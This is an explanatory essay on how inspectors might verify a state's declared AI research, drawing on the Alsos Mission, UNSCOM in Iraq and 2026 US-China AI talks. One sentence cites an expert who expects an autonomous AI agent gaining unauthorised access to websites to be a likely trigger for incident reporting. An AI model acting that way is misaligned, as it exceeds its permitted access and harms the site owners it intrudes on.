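# How inspectors could audit and inventory a rival state's AI research

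## What inspectors would be asked to establish

In arms control, an audit of a state's AI research is an examination by outsiders of what its laboratories have recorded, built and found. The inspectors, who might come from a rival government or an international body, would try to learn whether the state is keeping an agreement that limits AI development. No such agreement exists as of early December 2026, so any account of how an audit would work describes proposals. Governments have attempted similar work since the 1940s, trying to learn what another country's scientists knew about nuclear weapons, germ warfare and missiles, sometimes from a distance and sometimes with access to that country's documents.

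### Declarations and what can be wrong with them

States that limit their weapons seldom rely on each other's word. Instead, they set up a verification regime, the agreed rules and bodies they use to check each other's compliance. Checking usually starts from a declaration, in which the inspected party (the state or organisation whose records, sites and models the inspectors examine) states what it holds and does. If the declaration has enough detail, it can serve as an inventory, a list of records, models, data and equipment that inspectors can check item by item. For example, it would need to give the serial number and room number of each research computer, not just say that there are about forty.

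A declaration can be correct without being complete. Suppose a tenant moves out and gives the landlord a list of three keys, two for the front door and one for the cellar. The landlord tries all three and they fit, so the list is correct. But the tenant may have had another front-door key cut and left it with a friend. Trying the three keys again won't reveal the fourth, so the landlord needs evidence from outside the list, such as the locksmith's order book or a neighbour who saw the friend let himself in.

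The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, tests whether a state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct, meaning that what it declares is true, and complete, meaning that it omits nothing the state had to declare. Inspectors test correctness by examining the declared items. Completeness is much harder to test because they have to look everywhere else for undeclared items, and even if they find none, verifying the declared items cannot prove that the list is complete. A single undeclared item is enough to show that it is not.

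Suppose the tenant produces a locksmith's receipt from March for exactly three keys. The receipt helps only if the locksmith really wrote it in March. A record is authentic if it is what its holder says it is, was made on the date it bears, and has not been altered since. An authentic receipt can still be wrong if the locksmith made an honest mistake, and a forged one may happen to give the right number.

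### Conquest, imposed disarmament and consent

How much a foreign reader can do with a state's research records depends on how that reader came by them.

After a conquest, the occupier holds the buildings, the files and often the scientists. The American and British teams that followed their armies into Germany in 1945 needed no German official's permission to open a safe. They could carry off the originals, detain the researchers and question them separately. They had no declaration to check, so they had to compile the inventory themselves. Their main obstacles were papers that someone had burnt or buried before the teams arrived and knowledge that nobody had written down. Unlike inspectors, they wanted to use much of what they found.

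Disarmament imposed after a war leaves the defeated government in office. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had broad formal rights to enter sites, copy or remove documents and interview staff, backed by sanctions and the threat of force. But Iraqi ministries still ran the sites, employed the staff and kept the archives, so the inspectors had to exercise these rights against officials who had reasons to delay. They also had to start from a declaration by the Iraqi government, which had a motive to falsify it.

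Inspection by consent gives inspectors only the powers written into the agreement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of an American missile plant and American inspectors watched those of a Soviet one, but neither team had a right to see the design files inside. Such agreements often provide for managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Some also allow challenge inspections, which are made at short notice at suspected sites, whether declared or not. Each side also keeps its national technical means, which are its own satellites, signals interception and other sensors, and which it can use without anyone's permission. A party that dislikes the arrangement can obstruct it or, in most cases, withdraw.

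An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to rest on consent, since neither can occupy or dictate to the other. The captured archives of 1945 are still relevant, mainly as an upper bound on what inspectors could learn. If occupiers who held all the surviving papers missed things, inspectors who see only a negotiated fraction should expect to miss more. Consent does have one advantage, because a government that wants the agreement to last has a reason to help inspectors find their way around its files, while a prisoner may have none.

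### What an AI laboratory holds

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single memory card. Someone could keep a spare copy, as a tenant might keep a spare key, without needing a specialist to make it.

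A training run is the computation that produces or alters a model's weights. During the run, the laboratory saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so one run can leave many usable versions of a model. Laboratories also build new models from old ones, and a model's lineage is the record of which model, data and code went into it. Inference is running a finished model to get outputs.

The unit for the size of these computations is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. There are two ways to estimate the total for a training run. From the hardware side, multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the time. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From the model side, a common rule of thumb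 is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. I have chosen the figures to agree, but a real run should show similar agreement, and a large gap between the two estimates would give an inspector something to ask about.

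The three inputs to AI progress are compute, algorithms and data. Compute means chips and the time they spend running. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into a capable model, covering the model's internal design, the training procedure, and the techniques for getting better answers at inference. Data includes text, code, human ratings, automatically marked practice problems, and the outputs of other models.

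### Why an agreement might restrict research

Proposals to limit AI tend to begin with compute because chips are physical objects, few companies can make the advanced ones, and large collections of them use a noticeable amount of power. The United States already restricts China's compute through export controls, which require no agreement with China. The Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November 2026, with measures that reach overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But export controls give American officials no right to see what a Chinese laboratory does with the chips it has.

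A limit on compute alone does not restrict research on algorithms and data. As an illustration, suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10²⁵ FLOP, and researchers halve the compute needed for a given result each year. After three years, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. After five years, the equivalent would be 32 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without anyone having broken the rule. If efficiency improved more slowly, models trained at the cap would still reach these levels, but later.

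The parties could lower the cap to compensate. To hold capability steady for five years under the same assumption, they would have to lower it to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. With the chips in the earlier example, a 100-day run takes about 2,900 chips at the original cap and about 90 at the lowered one. Far more organisations can obtain 90 chips than 2,900, so each reduction makes the compute limit harder to police. Better data has a similar effect, and a laboratory can produce some of that data by running inference on a model it already has, which a cap on training runs does not restrict.

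For these reasons, some proposals would also restrict research. They distinguish controlled research, which an agreement would allow but monitor, from prohibited research, which it would ban. At least one draft agreement defines prohibited research. Another proposal, whole-lab inspection, would give a rival's inspectors physical access to an AI company and read-only access to its records.

There are good objections to banning algorithmic research. A cap on compute already slows it to some extent, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips and some methods prove useful only in large training runs. Research is also much harder to detect than a data centre. A new training method may be a few dozen lines of code, or something an engineer remembers from a previous job, and a ban that nobody can check mainly restricts the party that intended to comply. Work that makes a model more capable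 may also make it cheaper to run or easier to control, so a broad ban would stop research that both sides want.

What inspectors would have to establish depends largely on how fast algorithms and data would improve under a compute cap. If progress were slow, inspectors could count chips and the parties could revise the cap every few years. If it were fast, either the cap would soon fall to a level that nobody could monitor, or the agreement would have to cover research, which would require more intrusive inspections.

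### The talks between Washington and Beijing

So far the two governments have agreed to talk, as they had before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima later that year that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

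The current dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both, and their teams had held a first session by the time China's commerce ministry described the arrangement in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The formal announcement came with Xi's state visit to Washington that month. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced much the same terms under the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Before the summit, Trump wrote of the technology that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and said China held the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel'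 for AI incidents* (2026).

The incident channel is the closest thing to a tool that a verification regime could use, but it is still a long way off. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the broadcaster VOA in October that each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought one likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Even a working channel would carry only what the notifying government chose to send, and the other government would gain no right to inspect for itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship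 could support.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

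That understanding is the most specific outcome of the Shenzhen meeting, but VOA noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. An inspector would therefore have no published text to check either state's conduct against. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but there is no confirmation that it met that day or of any result. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*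 (2026). Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on its AI development or foreign inspection of its laboratories, and Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### The questions an audit has to answer

If the two governments ever agreed to limits that covered research, their inspectors would have to establish whether the declaration was true. They would check whether the listed models exist, whether the listed training runs produced them, and whether the supporting logs are authentic.

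Inspectors would also have to establish whether a laboratory had left anything out. It could describe nine projects accurately and omit a tenth, or declare a model but not the checkpoint that a second team was using to build another.

Inspectors would also have to judge the significance of the research. Suppose a true and complete declaration includes notes on a method that cut the compute for a small training run by a third. The inspectors would still have to decide whether the saving would carry over to a large run, whether the method falls under a ban, and how much closer it brings the laboratory to a model the agreement was meant to prevent. Competent inspectors could disagree on these questions even after reading the same notes.

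## Seizing a defeated state's research records

The Allied armies that invaded Germany in 1944 and 1945 brought scientists to find out how far German research had advanced. The best-documented group is the Alsos Mission, a small American unit whose main task was to determine whether Germany was close to building an atomic bomb.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the American atomic bomb, took charge of atomic intelligence in 1943. He guarded his own programme so closely that ordinary intelligence officers did not know enough to recognise a German one, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). He therefore needed a unit with its own scientists. The historian Houghton follows that unit through the Manhattan Project's files in *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013).

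The mission started badly in Italy in December 1943. Four scientists spent weeks waiting for an advance that had stalled south of Rome, then went home with very little information about German atomic research. When Rome fell the following June, the mission's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, immediately took control of the laboratories there, but he had no scientist with him who could use their contents. One took two weeks to arrive.

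By then Alsos had a new scientific chief, Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who spoke French and German and personally knew most of the scientists he was supposed to investigate. He understood nuclear fission but had not worked on the American bomb, so he had no secrets to give away if the Germans caught him. Goudsmit would choose the targets, Pash would get him there, and Goudsmit would judge what they found. Besides secret reports, Goudsmit planned to examine German scientific publications and university courses to learn what the Germans still discussed openly and which subjects they were favouring.

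### The trail to Strasbourg

In August 1944, Alsos searched the university at Rennes and found catalogues, manuscripts and German publications as recent as March of that year. These papers were useful mainly for locating people and their workplaces. They also referred to a new German institution at Strasbourg, in Alsace.

Pash reached Paris with the first French tanks on 25 August and found Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the leading French nuclear physicist. Joliot-Curie believed the Germans had made little progress towards a bomb, but Goudsmit decided that he knew nothing about work inside Germany. He knew more about his own laboratory, where several German physicists had worked during the occupation. Their names gave Alsos people to look for, and their presence suggested that a German programme of some kind existed. The OSS, the American wartime intelligence agency, then supplied a University of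 Strasbourg catalogue that listed three nuclear physicists on the staff. One was Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Werner Heisenberg, whom the Americans took to be the head of the German project.

A catalogue proves only that a physicist has a post, but in late September Alsos got stronger evidence from Dutch scientists at the Philips laboratory in Eindhoven. They said that Strasbourg was doing atomic research and that Philips had built special equipment for it. Alsos now had leads to the same university from a university library, an intelligence agency and a supplier, but none of them indicated how far the work had got.

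In Brussels, a mining company's head of uranium had told the Alsos mission that more than 1,000 tons had gone to Germany since the occupation began. German customers had bought less than a ton a month before the war. This was the most worrying thing Alsos had learned so far, and it found nothing in the university catalogues to explain it.

### Reading the physicists' letters

Pash entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found the physicists' homes empty. The next day he bluffed the city hospital's director into taking him to a laboratory on the grounds, where he found Rudolf Fleischmann and several colleagues dressed as medical staff. Von Weizsäcker had already left the city. The prisoners refused to discuss their work, and their support staff knew too little to help.

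Goudsmit arrived on 3 December. In an account quoted by HistoryNet, he describes the evening he and a colleague started reading the files, by candles and a gas lamp, while German guns shelled the city. Much of the material was not secret. Goudsmit called it "just the usual gossip between colleagues", and the writers often used only first names or abbreviated names. Most intelligence officers would have learned little from it, but Goudsmit knew who the people were and which problems anyone building a bomb would have to solve.

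There were two known routes to a bomb. One was to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain the explosion, from the far more common uranium-238. Goudsmit found that the Germans were having serious trouble with this and had produced no significant amount of uranium-235. The other route was to build a reactor and use it to make plutonium. In August 1944, the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor and were still unsure of the design. They had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed almost two years earlier.

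He also learned that the German leadership had given the project high priority and that the army was taking part, so he could not attribute the small scale of the work to lack of interest. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one before the war ended, and later wrote that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

Gossip can be more trustworthy than official reports on such a question. A laboratory director reporting to a ministry has a reason to exaggerate because he wants money, while a physicist who tells a friend that his experiment isn't working has much less to gain. Letters also show what people spend their time on. Scientists who were close to a bomb would probably have been worrying about factories and engineers, but these scientists were still worrying about the design of an experiment.

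The weak step in Goudsmit's inference was the assumption that a large project elsewhere would have left some trace in the papers he had read, which were those of one university and its correspondents. Von Weizsäcker's standing made that assumption reasonable, because it was hard to imagine a German bomb project without him and Heisenberg. But the Manhattan Project proved that a government could keep a very large programme secret.

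Troops could test some of what Goudsmit found by going to the places named in the papers. One sheet bore the letterhead of Heisenberg's institute, with its new address and telephone number in Hechingen, a small town in south-west Germany. Other letters mentioned Tailfingen, Stadtilm and caves at Haigerloch. If Goudsmit was right, the troops would find small laboratories there.

### Who still had doubts

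Vannevar Bush, who directed American civilian war research, accepted the conclusion after questioning Goudsmit. Unlike Goudsmit, Bush knew how far the American programme had got, so he could compare the German one with it. General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, soon asked him whether the Allies should speed up their attack, accepting heavier casualties, to finish the war before a German bomb was ready. Bush relied on the conclusion and told him there was no need.

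Groves was more cautious. He had not seen the papers himself and relied on the judgement of Bush, Goudsmit and Pash. In March 1945, he told the head of army intelligence that the Strasbourg findings were the most complete and dependable information he had, but claimed only that they tended "to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us". The following month he wrote to General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that as long as the uranium ore Germany had seized in Belgium was hidden, "we could not be sure" that Germany was not preparing to use atomic weapons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces the memo.

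This is hard to reconcile with Houghton's view that an American agent had dispelled any remaining doubt in December 1944. The agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol and orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. At dinner afterwards, Heisenberg said that Germany had almost certainly lost the war. Berg decided that the German programme posed no threat and did not shoot him. But a physicist with a secret weapon was unlikely to reveal it at dinner, and Groves evidently wanted better evidence.

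Houghton argues that Alsos's main purpose in 1945 was to keep German uranium, laboratories and physicists away from the Soviet Union. Groves would have wanted to do that even if he had been certain that Germany had no bomb, so the mission's further ten months in the field are weaker evidence of doubt than they seem.

Goudsmit, Pash, Bush and Groves all wrote confidently about Strasbourg in their memoirs, when they already knew the outcome. The memos of March and April 1945 are better evidence of how far the letters had persuaded Groves at the time.

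### Checking the letters against people and uranium

The Allies crossed the Rhine in March 1945, and Alsos began to reach the places named in the letters. In Heidelberg, the physicist Walther Bothe told Goudsmit that heavy water was in short supply and listed the people working on the German project. His figures add up to 22 people outside his own group, including one physicist's wife. Bothe's laboratory had the only working German cyclotron, a particle accelerator used in nuclear research, while the United States had about twenty.

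Bothe's list supported Goudsmit's conclusion, but Houghton reports that it omitted the laboratory the German army had set up at Stadtilm. Alsos went there anyway because it already had evidence of a laboratory in the town. It found a pit for an unfinished reactor in the cellar of an old schoolhouse. Goudsmit thought the operation was on the scale of a rather poor university. Kurt Diebner, who ran the group, had left two days earlier with most of the equipment and his research documents.

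The team found the uranium at a plant near Stassfurt in mid-April. Allied bombs and looters had wrecked the offices, and the plant's records were scattered. But the manager had kept a copy of the inventory at home, which the team used to account for about 1,100 tons of ore. The ore was in barrels in sheds above ground, and many of the barrels had broken open with age.

Groves had estimated that about 1,200 tons were taken from Belgium, so roughly 100 tons were missing. Some of the difference may be rounding, and some may be ore that German factories had already processed. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, so if half the weight of the missing ore was uranium, it contained about 350 kilograms of uranium-235, in principle enough for several bombs. But only a very large separation plant could have extracted it, and according to the Strasbourg letters the Germans were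 far from having one.

The letters made the missing 100 tons much less alarming. The barrels in turn reduced the worry that there was a secret factory the letters didn't mention, because most of the ore such a factory would have needed was sitting unused in a shed.

Alsos took Haigerloch on 23 April and found an experimental reactor in a cave under a cliff. The scientists measured it and judged it too small to have sustained a chain reaction. The fuel was missing, and the captured physicists denied knowing where it was until one of them, Karl Wirtz, gave in and led the team to heavy water in an old mill and uranium buried in a field. Von Weizsäcker revealed that his papers were behind his house, and Goudsmit recovered them from a metal drum in a cesspool there. They were a complete set of reports on the German project, and they agreed with the gossip he had already gathered.

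The physicists' private conversations provided one more test. From July 1945, the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge with hidden microphones. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima, they were shocked that the Americans had built a bomb so quickly. Their reaction was probably genuine, since Heisenberg had laughed when Diebner wondered aloud whether the house had microphones.

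### Sorting the mass of technical papers

Alsos had one main question, while other Allied organisations wanted information on jet engines, rockets, chemicals, machine tools and much else. They often wanted to visit the same factories. *Plan in Place to Capture Nazi Secrets*, a popular history, says the American air force's technical teams competed with at least 32 other Allied groups.

To limit the confusion, the Allied command set up a committee with equal numbers of British and American members to rank requests for scientific and technical intelligence. Pash thought it caused delays. He filled several of the American seats with Alsos people and then persuaded the command to handle atomic matters separately. The committee's successor, the Combined Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee (CIOS), kept joint lists of targets and sent teams of specialists to investigate them. After Germany surrendered,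 the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee (BIOS) and the Field Information Agency, Technical (FIAT) continued the work.

The investigators wrote up each site for readers who would never go there. Duke University Libraries' *Collections Highlight* gives the example of a team that visited a disused salt mine about 1,200 feet underground, where Siemens had planned to make aircraft instruments. The team found wiring and machinery in place and chambers laid out for about 2,000 workers in two shifts. They judged that the plant had been within a month of being ready when American troops captured it, which they could not have learned from a blueprint alone.

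Seized documents took much longer to deal with than seized buildings. The Air Documents Research Center in London began sorting German aviation papers in 1945, and the work then moved to Wright Field in Ohio under the Air Documents Division. Lists and short summaries were the quickest aids to produce. The National Air and Space Museum's *Captured German Documents (World War II)* describes microfilmed papers from Peenemünde, the German army's rocket station, with lists and indexes by a US Army translation centre in Virginia. *United States Army Air Forces, Air Matériel Command T-2, Air Documents Division* (Case, Sanchez and Mellinger, 2014) catalogues 63 boxes of abstracts and translations on aeronautics. The military did some of the translating, as did aircraft companies such as Lockheed, whose engineers understood the subject.

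A list helps someone who knows which report he wants, but an engineer who wants everything on wing flutter needs a subject index. The Americans found that surprisingly hard to make. The Central Air Documents Office's *Proceedings of the Conference on Problems of Centralized Documentation* (1949) describe the attempt. The office had taken over from the Air Documents Division, and its index had to cover aeronautical research from any country.

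Work on the subject headings began early in 1947, almost two years after the German surrender. The staff sent a questionnaire to 3,000 senior members of a professional institute and 2,000 users of the documents service, asking about their specialties. They grouped the answers into about fifty divisions. For each division, they collected existing classification schemes, drafted a set of headings, mailed the draft to specialists and then visited them to discuss it. Where the specialists disagreed, the staff sometimes had to consult them several times. About 2,000 experts helped. In April 1949, the staff were still considering whether to drop two of the divisions.

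Colonel A. A. Arnhym, the office's director, wrote in his foreword to the proceedings that a thorough literature search had become so slow and expensive that engineers often skipped it and started from scratch, at the risk of repeating other people's work. A government could therefore own a captured report and still pay someone to rediscover its contents.

Goudsmit managed without an index because he had one question and could ignore everything that did not bear on it. The cataloguers had to prepare for questions that nobody had asked yet. This suggests that inspectors who want to know how far a rival has got can have an answer long before anyone finishes the catalogue, but those who need to know everything the rival has would have to complete it first.

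### The limits of seizure

The most obvious problem is that seizure came late. The Americans had feared a German bomb since 1942, but they did not have good evidence against it until the last weeks of 1944. If the fear had been justified, Germany might have used the bomb before Alsos reached the papers. Under an agreement to limit research, inspectors would need to notice a violation while there was still time to respond.

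The captured record was also incomplete. In 1944 the head of army intelligence had warned that retreating troops and looters would quickly destroy scientific evidence, and what Alsos found at Stassfurt confirmed his warning. The Gestapo moved Diebner and his papers. Other material lay hidden in a field and a cesspool until its owners chose to give it up, and decades later UN inspectors found hidden caches of documents in Iraq. The Allies destroyed evidence too. In March 1945, Groves had 612 bombers attack a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because the Soviet army was going to reach it first. The attack probably also destroyed any useful records there.

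Even the victors had too few people who could understand the records they seized. Alsos had 33 scientists across all fields at the end of August 1944, and 19 on a staff of 114 when the war in Europe ended. Suppose a specialist needs half an hour to summarise a technical report. He could summarise 4,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours, so 100,000 reports would occupy 25 specialists for a year. Laboratories at home want these same specialists back. Bell Laboratories asked for the return of one of its physicists, James Fisk, after he had spent less than two months in Italy, arguing that the mission was not making good use of him.

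The Allies also seized material to keep it from others. This worked fairly well with uranium, because a barrel shipped to Britain was no longer available to Germany or the Soviet Union. It would work much less well with an AI model, because inspectors who took a copy of the weights would learn what the laboratory had built, but every other copy would still be usable.

The Americans soon had to assess a rival without any of these powers. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but learned in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had already tested one. Houghton puts much of the blame on the Americans themselves, who had let their wartime intelligence organisation fall apart and assumed they had years to rebuild it. But its successors also had no captured papers and very little other information from the Soviet Union, so they had to estimate Soviet progress largely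 from the American and German programmes.

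## Iraq and the problem of an incomplete archive

The inspectors who went to Iraq after the Gulf War had wider legal rights than a consenting government is likely to grant. For four years they believed they knew most of the facts about Iraq's weapons, until they learned in August 1995 that they did not. Afterwards they distrusted every gap in Iraq's records, including some that probably existed only because Iraq had destroyed the weapons and the paperwork.

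### Powers on paper and in practice

In April 1991 the Security Council assigned Iraq's nuclear programme to the IAEA, and its chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq accepted the inspectors' rights in an exchange of letters that May. Inspectors could go to any location without notice, whether Iraq had declared it or not. They could also interview staff, copy records, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad for analysis. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, described these rights in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006).

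Early inspections fell short of what these rights allowed. *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000) describes the first visit by Kay, who led several of the IAEA's teams. American satellites had photographed Iraqis burying large objects beside their main nuclear research site before the first inspectors came, and digging them up as the inspectors left. Kay's team went to find the objects, but the head of the IAEA still wanted his teams to give at least a day's notice of where they were going, and the Iraqis used the time to move the equipment. When the Iraqis refused him entry to one camp, Kay photographed the equipment over the fence from the roof of a Land Rover.

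In late September 1991, an IAEA team found a large quantity of papers on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons, according to UNSCOM's chronology of main events. Iraqi officials took some of them back. The inspectors refused to hand over a second set, and Iraq would not let them leave with it, so they stayed in the car park for four days. The 44 inspectors slept in cars and buses outside the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*. Iraq gave way after the president of the Security Council threatened action by the Council's members.

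The papers showed that Iraq was designing an implosion bomb, in which explosives crush a core of nuclear material, and that it was closer to a workable design than to having enough enriched uranium. Kay's inspectors also used the 45,000 pages they had seized that month to list the foreign companies that had sold Iraq parts, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq* reported.

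Iraq complained that the team had photocopied the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff, in a protest that the United Nations (1991) catalogues as *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*. The files were useful because they gave names and specialities, the same reason Goudsmit had wanted a university catalogue. Iraq also had grounds to ask where the information went. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991) revealed that inspectors had briefed the State Department on the papers by satellite telephone from the car park.

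### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

Two days after Kay's IAEA team photographed the hidden equipment, Iraq responded by forming a committee to decide what to do about the weapons and materials it had kept back, though this took years to come out. The committee, led by Tariq Aziz, one of Iraq's most senior ministers, chose to declare the nuclear programme. According to *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (Butler 1998), an unofficial text of a briefing by UNSCOM's then chairman, UNSCOM came to believe that the committee also ordered the secret destruction of much of the rest.

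Iraq admitted this destruction in March 1992. It said that in 1991 it had declared 48 operational missiles but withheld 85 more, along with over half of its chemical munitions, and had destroyed the undeclared weapons that summer. It still denied having any biological weapons. The Security Council had required Iraq to destroy such weapons under international supervision. Iraq later told the Council that it had done the work "entirely unrecorded" because nobody had expected to have to prove it.

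When inspectors supervise the destruction of a missile, they can write down its serial number first. Iraq had destroyed these weapons unsupervised, so inspectors had to count scrap. Iraq said it had blown up and buried about 100 tonnes of missile engine parts at Al Alam, near the town of Tikrit, but UNSCOM could account for only 12 tonnes. Iraq then said it had dug most of the parts up again in 1992 and melted them down. UNSCOM looked for the ingots from this and four other meltings, and could verify about 50 of an estimated 200 tonnes. Iraq then said some of the metal had gone into rivers and canals. All of this could have been true, but each new explanation made the evidence harder to check.

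Some of Iraq's false figures were harder to spot. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in the summer of 1991, when it had destroyed 83. Iraq had used missiles in secret tests and was trying to build its own engines, and if it had reported only 83, the inspectors would have asked what had happened to the other six. An inventory can therefore add up because someone has changed one entry to hide a gap in another.

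UNSCOM nevertheless thought it was close to finishing. In June 1995 it told the Security Council that it had a good overall picture of the missile and chemical programmes, and that its monitoring would detect any attempt to revive them. Biological weapons were the large exception. *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998) quoted these statements back to UNSCOM to show that it had once been satisfied.

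### The chicken farm

On 7 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad for Jordan. He had run Iraq's prohibited weapons programmes for long periods and knew what the inspectors had missed. UNSCOM reported the episode two months later in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq had been threatening to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. Within days of his departure, it dropped the deadline and invited UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, back to Baghdad. Tariq Aziz told Ekeus that Hussein Kamel had hidden information from the inspectors and from his own government.

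On 17 August, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. On 4 August it had still denied this in what it called a full, final and complete disclosure. On 20 August, as he prepared to leave, Ekeus complained publicly that he had received no documents to support the new statements. An Iraqi general then asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that the general said had belonged to Hussein Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found wooden and metal boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes, photographs and some prohibited missile components.

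UNSCOM's October 1995 report put the cache at "well over half a million pages", most of them about the nuclear programme, while Butler's 1998 briefing put it at "millions of pages". The lower figure is probably more accurate, because it came from staff who had just unpacked and inventoried the boxes. Even at half a million pages, the cache was more than ten times as large as the September 1991 haul.

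The inspectors now had to revise their findings in nearly every field. They learned that Iraq had built and tested its own engines for Scud-type missiles, flown chemical warheads in three tests, and designed missiles to reach 3,000 kilometres. It had also worked on a missile to carry a nuclear bomb. As recently as 1993 and 1994, Iraq had secretly tried to copy missile-guidance gyroscopes, using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring. UNSCOM had therefore misjudged both Iraq's past work and its own ability to detect a revival.

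UNSCOM conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and that its own favourable conclusions had generally relied on accepting Iraq's declarations as true. Türk and van Walsum (1999) circulated this assessment in the *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands and Slovenia*.

The papers were only part of the reason for the change. Iraq had admitted to the biological bombs and warheads three days before anyone opened the chicken house, presumably because it expected Hussein Kamel to talk. The papers mattered most where Iraq was still withholding information. It admitted to a large programme to make VX, a very toxic nerve agent, only after UNSCOM's chemists confronted it with what they had found in the boxes.

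### Had someone been through the boxes first?

Until the farm visit, Iraq claimed to have destroyed all its weapons papers in 1991. UNSCOM had never believed this, since the programmes had cost billions of dollars. Iraq now said that a "high authority" had ordered the directors of the weapons sites to pack their most important documents that summer and give them to men from the security services, who left no receipts. Engineers from the missile projects confirmed that they had selected documents to hand over. The cache was therefore incomplete from the start, and the dispute was over whether someone had removed more of it in August 1995.

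UNSCOM's fullest case on this point is in the documents section of Butler's briefing to the Security Council on 3 and 4 June 1998, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies posted as *Iraq Documents* in August 2008. UNSCOM showed the Council aerial photographs of the farm from three dates. On 26 July 1995, about ten shipping containers stood between two sheds. On 9 August, after Hussein Kamel's escape, the containers were gone, trucks were moving in and out, and boxes and crates were stacked near where the inspectors would later find the papers. On 19 August, the day before Ekeus arrived, UNSCOM could see no trucks or containers.

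Iraq said the containers had carried the annual potato harvest, but UNSCOM found no similar containers in photographs from other years. The farm's manager said that the Special Security Organization, which guarded the regime's secrets, had detained him on 9 August. High-level defectors said the papers had been in several places around Baghdad the day before, including officials' homes. UNSCOM suggested that the security men had collected the papers at the farm, spent nine days sorting what Iraq would surrender from what it would keep, and then called in the inspectors.

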